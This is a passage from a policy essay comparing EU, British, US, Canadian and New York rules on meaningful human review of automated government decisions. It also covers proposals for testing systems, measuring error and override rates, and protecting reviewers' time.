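A system in the listed areas is also exempt from high-risk status if it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment, and does not materially influence the outcome. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The supplier of an interview summariser like the British one could claim the exemption in an EU country by arguing that the summary merely prepares the official's work. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that this argument fails if the official relies on the summary to decide.

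Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system

Under Article 26, the agency must give this task to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

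The housing agency could meet most of these requirements without changing how the official works. It would need a screen that explains each recommendation, a button to reject it, and a training session on automation bias. If she then follows 99 percent of the recommendations, neither she nor the agency breaks Article 14, because the article concerns what she is able to do. The requirements don't guarantee her time to read the file. Lawyers can argue that "support" includes enough time, but no court has ruled on that.

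The clause on automation bias is unusual in naming a psychological problem, but it requires only awareness. An official who knows about the bias still has only five minutes per file. The clause would be more effective if regulators read it together with the requirement for support and made agencies show that their reviewers can act on what they know.

The Act also requires agencies to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them, and people can ask for an explanation of the part it played. British asylum applicants currently get no such notice. Under the Act, a public body must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, and how people will oversee the system, before first using it.

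These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Negotiators agreed on new dates in May, according to *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a report from SCL, a society for technology lawyers. Digital Policy Alert reports that the new timetable also covers the duty to inform people. The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect in July and moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act, adopted in 2024, also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. An agency that buys software now to meet a savings target can therefore have more than a year to settle into a routine before Article 14 applies to that software.

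### Britain's law of 2025

British law had its own copy of Article 22 until 5 February 2026, when new rules replaced it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an agency may generally let software make a significant decision alone if the agency informs the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the decision.

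A narrower ban remains for decisions that use sensitive data. An agency can automate these only if the person explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Disability benefits depend on health data, and asylum claims usually involve religion, politics, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Agencies therefore gain the most freedom over decisions such as parking fines. Illness is often the reason somebody needs a home, but the new freedom covers housing support only if the agency leaves out information about it.

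The Act also defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision results from profiling. This is clearer than the EU's wording because it requires the human involvement to be meaningful. However, ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not. A government with a large backlog could use this power to declare that a brief check is enough, which would benefit its own departments.

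The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity "to accept, reject or influence the decision". The housing official would pass this test without opening any files, because she would have the opportunity to intervene even if she never used it.

### What the British regulator expects

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, explains the phrase in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which it published in draft in March. A person is meaningfully involved if they:

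- review the decision at a point where they can really affect it
- are able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case. Checking a random sample is not enough, because the people outside the sample get no human involvement. Designing the software or typing in the data does not count as human involvement either, so the Dutch student grant typists would not qualify. The review must happen before the decision affects the person, and the organisation should keep a record of it.

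The housing official can meet the first three criteria if her managers actually let her change decisions, and a good training course would deal with the fourth. The last is the hardest to meet in five minutes. Because the regulator looks at each decision separately, she may be meaningfully involved in the short files but merely sign the long ones. If 300 of her 1,000 files are short enough to read in that time, the agency has made 700 automated decisions and must give those applicants the safeguards. Since it cannot easily tell the two groups apart, it would be more cautious to give everyone the safeguards.

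The regulator took a similar view before the law changed. Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, summarises an earlier post in which the regulator said that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system. If such reviewers cannot show that they genuinely assessed the output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The housing official fits this description. She can keep agreeing with the system 99 percent of the time, but her agency has to prove that she genuinely assessed its output.

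The earlier post also said that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for an override, but the five criteria in the 2026 draft do not mention this. That is a pity, because a SNAP caseworker who departs from the software risks having an error counted, however much formal authority he has.

The draft could also leave a gap for systems that apply fixed rules. The regulator distinguishes a system that evaluates personal information from one that simply applies a rule set by a person, such as a shop's system that accepts only certain payment cards. It says that the person who set the shop's rule made the decision. A 250-day residence requirement could look like such a rule, and so could Robodebt's averaging. But the draft also lists benefit refusals and tax calculations among decisions with legal effects, so the regulator may not intend to leave them out. The final text should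 settle whether such rules are covered, since fixed rules caused two of the largest failures on record.

The guidance is not final. The ICO plans to build a statutory code on it, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The regulator still called the guidance forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), its report on online advertising published on 13 November.

Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. If the housing agency uses no sensitive data, it may continue as before, as long as it informs applicants and lets them ask for a human. Some applicants would benefit because they would learn that software had effectively decided their case. But many would not ask for a human, and the person who reconsiders the case may also have only five minutes.

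Organisations can also avoid the safeguards by describing their systems differently. The ICO's impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and concludes that true automation is rare because people remain involved in many systems. That conclusion is too generous if people only give a quick signature. In a government survey the assessment cites, 84 percent of organisations using AI said they checked the outputs, but only 67 percent reported significant checking, and both figures are self-reported.

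The same assessment links adoption to pressure for efficiency and cites a government estimate that algorithms for detecting welfare fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. A department that has promised savings on that scale will have a financial reason not to give reviewers half an hour per case.

### The evidence that each test would require

The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies, so the housing agency would have to produce evidence about the official's work. The table shows which evidence is relevant under each test. The British column follows the draft guidance.

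| Evidence | EU: Article 22 after SCHUFA | EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per file | No minimum, but little time suggests reliance on the system | No minimum, arguably part of "support" | No minimum, but enough to consider the relevant facts |
| Authority to overrule | Helps, but not if she hardly ever uses it | Required | Required |
| Competence | Helps to show independent judgment | Required | Required, including the system's limits |
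| Access to the file | Helps to show that other facts counted | Not mentioned, though she must be able to interpret the output | Needed in practice to consider the relevant facts |
| Override record | Very important, especially for recommended refusals | No specific duty to record overrides | A record of her part in each decision |

None of the tests sets a minimum review time, although time is the biggest factor in whether the other safeguards work. A fixed minimum would be crude, since five minutes is plenty for some files and far too little for others. A regulator could instead compare the average review time with the average file length. The agency already has both figures, and they are harder to misrepresent than a statement that staff are fully responsible.

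An agency could easily meet the British requirement to record involvement with just a box labelled "I have considered all relevant information", which the official would tick 1,000 times. A better record would note which documents she opened and which fact mattered most, but writing it would take some of the five minutes.

Suppose the agency hires more staff and gives her thirty minutes per file. She reads everything, and because the system is good she changes only 1 percent of its recommendations. She would probably pass all three tests, even though her override rate is the same as before. The British criteria describe this difference best because they focus on what she did with the file. The EU's ban has the stronger consequence, since an agency that fails its test must stop automating the decision unless a law authorises it.

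### Proposals to weaken Article 22

The EU may change its own ban through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission's text sets out when automated decisions are allowed and clarifies that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would loosen Article 22, which is a prohibition with limited exceptions.

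The change would affect banks and employers more directly than benefits offices, which rely on national laws instead of contracts. But the Court of Justice relied partly on the present wording of Article 22 when it read the article as a ban, so rewriting it as a permission could reopen that question.

The member states have shown little enthusiasm. In February 2026 their negotiators received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), this draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The main points White lists in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* concern the definition of personal data, AI training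 and cookies.

The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, and the two could bring the Article 22 changes back as part of a wider deal. Until they agree on a final text, the ban and the SCHUFA ruling continue to apply in the EU.

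## Proposals for keeping officials answerable

Under European and British law, it matters whether the official at the end of a process had a real part in the decision. Critics would rather scrutinize the managers, who choose the software and set each official's daily quota of files. They want agencies to test their systems before using them, measure how well staff and software decide together, or limit each official's workload. All of these proposals take time or money, and governments have tried only some of them.

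### Justifying a system before using it

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require that a person keep discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input but don't define the word precisely.

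Green argues that most people cannot do what these policies expect. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they reassure the public about poor software and leave the person nearest the decision to take the blame. In Detroit, the police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

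Green's alternative has two stages, a written justification by the agency and then public review. The agency would have to explain why the software belongs in the decision. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software was. For other uses, whether the software is appropriate would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how well the software has performed in rigorous, open tests.

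| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Software tested poorly | Mostly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| Software tested well | Mostly or only software decides | Mostly or only people decide |

Where the table lists "mostly or only people", software may assist only if research shows that it improves people's decisions. The agency must also show that its staff can oversee the system. Green suggests laboratory tests with members of the public, then with practitioners, and a plan for recording overrides after launch.

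The agency then publishes its report and waits for approval. Since 2018, departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have similarly needed the city council's consent, after a public discussion, before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green would adapt the procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to comments. Under this scheme, Michigan would have had to publish the false-flag rate of its food assistance tool, and evidence that specialists notice wrong flags, before using the tool.

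Green may be too pessimistic about human reviewers for some of this work. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer cannot check at the time. But a caseworker can check whether software misread a pay stub by looking at the stub. People may therefore oversee document-reading tools fairly well if they have the time, and Green's tests would show how well they do it.

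In 2021 Green found no policy that required an agency to test staff and software together before launch, or to obtain public approval. Cities have tried the approval stage for surveillance, but the complete design remains a proposal. It could fail if the agency signs the contract before writing the report, or if few claimants take part in the review. Cohen, Edwards and colleagues warn in *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (2026) that extra rounds of consultation can favour organisations with money and lawyers, even when the purpose is to include the public.

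### Evaluation as a constitutional duty

Ho and colleagues reach a similar demand by way of the US Constitution, which forbids the state to take property without due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that this protects people who receive welfare benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it named three things to weigh when deciding how much procedure the state owes someone:

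- what the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure takes it wrongly, and how much a further safeguard would reduce that risk
- the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard

The argument depends on the risk of a wrong decision, which nobody can weigh without estimating its size. In an invented example, an agency uses software to end 10,000 people's benefits a year. Each wrong decision costs a family $2,400. A second look by an official costs $20 and catches 80 percent of the mistakes.

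| Share of decisions that are wrong | Families wrongly cut off | Benefits the second look would save | Cost of the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | $96,000 | $200,000 |
| 2% | 200 | $384,000 | $200,000 |

Besides comparing the two sums, judges consider that losing $2,400 hurts a poor family far more than it hurts a treasury. Even so, the case for the second look is much stronger at an error rate of 2 percent than at 0.5 percent. An agency that has never measured its error rate does not know which case it is in, so it cannot show that it struck a fair balance. Ho and colleagues conclude that due process requires agencies to measure the rate. They add that testing software before launch can prevent thousands of mistakes, whereas an appeal corrects one.

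Lawsuits have done little to improve the systems agencies use. In the federal case over Michigan's automated fraud findings, the court refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, so only four people remained in the case. It centered largely on the notices they had received, and the judges never had to consider how the agency should have designed or supervised the program. Missouri's food assistance agency, by contrast, kept its old process but had so few staff that applicants could hardly get an interview, then refused them for missing one. The court ordered the agency to report its average call waiting times and the share of refusals due to missed interviews. Ho and colleagues see this as a model for future cases, with judges requiring agencies to produce and defend such figures.

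No court has yet ruled that the Constitution requires agencies to evaluate their software, and Ho and colleagues accept that no existing law explicitly requires it. They also want to broaden a federal rule on unemployment claims, which allows software to decide where the facts lead to only one conclusion. They would apply it wherever software improves decisions in tests, for example if staff make errors in 25 percent of cases without the tool and 15 percent with it. That would change the rule's meaning, because the rule concerns the facts of one claim, not an average over many. A program could reduce errors on average but increase them for cleaners with irregular pay, so agencies would need to test it separately on such groups, as Ho and colleagues also recommend.

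### Testing chatbots and scoring a help line

To find out how much agencies know about their own tools, Ho and colleagues asked three questions of each of the chatbots that 26 states offered to people seeking unemployment benefits. Fourteen gave a helpful answer on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to bring, and six on whether someone who quit for health reasons could qualify. Georgia had announced that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99 percent of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents.

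Five states used generative AI, and their chatbots did better. When the researchers asked these five another eleven questions, Indiana's chatbot answered ten correctly and South Dakota's answered three. Florida's correctly stated the earnings rule, which required $4,500 in the example, but then told a claimant who had earned $7,000 that this was not enough. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but an agency that does not test its chatbot will not know how many remain. Under US law, people who rely on an official's wrong advice generally cannot hold the agency to it, and Ho and colleagues expect courts to treat chatbots the same way. A worker whom a chatbot wrongly discourages may therefore lose the benefit and have no legal claim.

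The audit was small, and it could not compare the chatbots with the states' phone staff because there are no public figures on those staff's accuracy. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has such figures for its own phone staff. It opened a telephone help line in 1974, and four years later Congress asked its own auditors to check it. The auditors called with test questions and found that 87 percent of the answers were correct. In 1987, using harder questions and better sampling, they found that 38 percent were wrong or incomplete. The IRS disputed the method and started its own test calls in 1988, which the auditors accepted as reliable by 1989. It now scores a random sample of recorded calls, and in 2023 it reported that 91.4 percent of answers on tax law were accurate.

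The scoring also exposed weak evidence for automation. In 1989 the IRS tried a program that told phone staff which questions to ask, and accuracy appeared to rise by 21 percentage points. Auditors then found that the agency had not checked whether staff used the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further funding until the IRS did more testing.

The help line is good evidence that a large agency can measure accuracy for decades. It is weaker evidence that agencies can do the same for benefit decisions, because a test question about tax has a known answer, while two careful officials may disagree about whether a worker had good reason to quit. An agency that publishes only its accuracy can also look better while helping fewer people. By 2008 the help line's error rate had fallen to 9 percent, but callers waited longer, and the IRS was planning for nearly three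 in ten calls to go unanswered.

Wisconsin credited an AI system with clearing its unemployment backlog in a month. The state worked with Google to train the model on four million past claims. The model could release a payment the agency had put on hold or leave the claim to staff, but it could not refuse anyone. The head of the unemployment division said it "made no mistakes". State auditors reported projected weekly error rates between 5.5 and 26.8 percent, and criticised the agency for testing accuracy only before the launch. The agency declined to test continuously, apparently because it thought this meant retraining the model. Staff may have made as many mistakes, but nobody measured their errors in a comparable way.

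### Canada's four levels

Canada has had binding rules on automated decision-making since 2019. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, requires them to assess each automated system before launch and publish the result. This requirement applies even when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A department therefore cannot avoid the rules by having an officer sign off on the decision, as it might try to do under Article 22.

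The assessment gives each system one of four levels. The table shows what each level required under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Expert review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | Up to 25% | Software may | None | None |
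| II: moderate | 26–50% | Software may | At least one expert | None |
| III: high | 51–75% | A person must | At least one expert | Head of the department |
| IV: very high | Over 75% | A person must | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

Staff training also increases with the level, from none at Level I to recurring, verified courses at Level IV. This is a sensible use of officials' time, since a decision about a parking permit needs less attention than one about a deportation.

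The weak point is the score, which comes from a questionnaire that departments complete themselves. The current version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about the impact on people and the type of decision account for only 60 of those points, or 36 percent. A system with the highest possible score on both would still be at Level II, where software may decide alone, unless it collected about 26 more points for its data, its design or the project. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a system looks safer when the department knows less about it.

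Good precautions can also lower a system's risk level. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the points for measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. A system with 95 risk points scores 56 percent and needs a human decision-maker. The deduction lowers the score to 48 percent and removes that requirement, so the applicant would lose the human decision-maker because the department had improved its paperwork, and perhaps its data.

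By April 2024, five years after the directive began, departments had published only 18 assessments (Western News, 2024). The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments concerned the immigration agency. IT departments had often run the early assessments, and an official involved thought technical experts alone might be poorly equipped to judge effects on people's rights.

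In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of 409 of its AI systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) linked the register to productivity and value for money as well as openness. The register makes the gap in assessments easier to investigate, though it doesn't prove that hundreds are missing, because many AI tools have no part in decisions about individuals. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of all 409 entries, examines whether such registers create accountability or only its appearance, and how they describe responsibility and discretion. The directive requires a person to make the serious decisions but does not limit how many that person makes in a day.

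### New York's protection for staff

New York's LOADinG Act, a 2024 law on automated decisions by state agencies, also covers the staff who would check those decisions. The version the legislature passed required meaningful human review of systems that affect people's benefits and rights, and regular assessments of those systems' effects. An amendment in early 2025 narrowed these duties and shifted the emphasis to a public inventory of AI systems, which the state's technology office maintains. The amended law still says that an agency's use of AI may not cause employees to lose their positions or override their rights under existing union agreements.

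If these protections prevent an agency from dismissing staff whose work software takes over, it has less reason to buy software just to cut the payroll, and it keeps the hours saved. Goldsmith and Yang's hope that officials will spend those hours on hard cases depends on this. But taxpayers save less, and some agencies may have to keep people whose work has disappeared.

An agency could still shrink by not replacing people who leave. This can happen quickly, as when 882 British asylum decision-makers left within 14 months. A stronger rule would protect the number of posts for reviewing decisions as well as the people who hold them. The New York law's effect on the quality of decisions is unknown, and an inventory of systems will not show it.

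### Rules about time and workload

Officials need time to read the file under any of these designs. Four kinds of rule could protect that time or reveal when officials don't have it.

| Rule | Purpose | Likely way round it | Nearest real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on files per official | Makes a staff shortage visible as a queue | Give out the longest files as if they were ordinary ones | None in the GDPR, the AI Act or Canada's directive |
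| Minimum average review time | Gives officials time to read | Leave files open on the screen | None in the same laws |
| Published override and reversal rates | Lets outsiders see whether officials and appeals correct the software | Change easy cases to improve the figures | Polish campaigners collected override rates from job centres |
| Random re-decision without the software's output | Compares assisted decisions with careful independent ones | Stop doing it when the backlog grows | US reviewers recheck food assistance cases, but know the original result |

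A minimum review time would be a useful test for Nevada. Ho and colleagues report that the state planned to use a Google tool that reads transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommends a decision. The tool reportedly cuts the work from several hours to five minutes, and officials stress that a person reviews every decision. A referee cannot reread a long hearing in five minutes, so either the work takes longer or the review is only partial. A former deputy director at the Department of Labor worried about staff under pressure to clear a backlog who need only tick a box.

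An override rate is most informative when reported with a reversal rate, the share of decisions that a later review or appeal changes. If officials almost never change the software's output and appeals often succeed, the officials are probably signing without checking. If both rates are low, the decisions may be good, or people may not be appealing because they don't understand the decision letter. Deciding a random sample of cases again can help distinguish these two explanations, because the sample includes people who never complained.

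The cost of re-deciding a case depends on how thorough the review is. The food assistance reviews cost roughly $2,200 per household, partly because reviewers repeat the interview. A review of the documents alone would be much cheaper. Ho and colleagues want civil servants to take on more of this work by helping to design systems, auditing random samples, and deciding the complicated cases and appeals themselves. People who mostly audit software may lose the skill they need to do it. Green cites research showing that skills decline when a machine takes over part of a job. Re-deciding cases from scratch would at least keep staff in practice.

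### What the safeguards cost, and who waits

The most obvious objection to requiring human review is that it uses up the savings from automation. In 2021 Connecticut introduced a program that prepared food assistance renewals, and cases then took longer on average, even without a strict review rule. Staff mistrusted the program and redid its work, which officials blamed partly on poor training. But if an agency's software saves money only when nobody checks it, the saving comes from skipping work that the law requires.

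The objection that delay also harms claimants is harder to answer. An agency with 12 officials and 64,000 applications a year can give each file 18 minutes. If a new rule requires an average of 30 minutes, the officials can decide only 38,400 a year, and after one year the backlog will be eight months' work. Some of the people waiting will be unable to pay the rent. Cohen and colleagues list such delays among the reasons agencies lose legitimacy.

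The agency could reduce the delay by allowing software to grant clear cases but never to refuse anyone, as Wisconsin did. If the software can safely grant 60 percent of applications, the agency's 12 officials have 45 minutes for each of the rest. Some payments will be wrong, and the agency should not recover them from families years later. Penalties for payment errors, like those in US food assistance, discourage this approach.

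Testing can also cause delay. Ho and colleagues concede that agencies may keep a bad manual process if every new tool needs an exhaustive study. They would match the tests to the stakes, exempt small pilots that have safeguards, and rely more on continuous checks than on long studies before launch. They also partly accept the complaint that testing only the software favours untested staff, and propose measuring the staff too. This makes the comparison fairer but adds to the cost.

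These tests need funding. The US Evidence Act, a federal law on evaluating programmes, came without enough money, and agencies have been slow to carry it out. Ho and colleagues suggest reserving part of each software contract for evaluation, paying vendors according to how much their software improves on the existing process, and funding regional evaluation centres. These ideas have precedents, such as payment by results for medical technology, but nobody has yet built them into a general system for benefits software.

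All these rules are most likely to fail by becoming box-ticking exercises. California requires an evaluation after any state IT services contract worth more than $500,000. The form asks for yes-or-no answers on whether the work was on time, within budget and up to the contract's standards. The answers would not show whether a program wrongly refuses people. The main argument for re-deciding a sample of cases is that it produces a number outsiders can reproduce, which makes it harder to fake. Cohen and colleagues propose a federal Office of Government Integrity to detect and disclose misuse of government technology. The office is only a proposal, but one like it could re-decide the sample and publish the result.

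An agency can still cut back on the checks when it is busiest, as Britain's Home Office did in 2023. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the software to stop recommending refusals whenever the agency failed to complete its quarterly sample, until the agency caught up. Managers under pressure to decide faster would then have their own reason to complete the checks.
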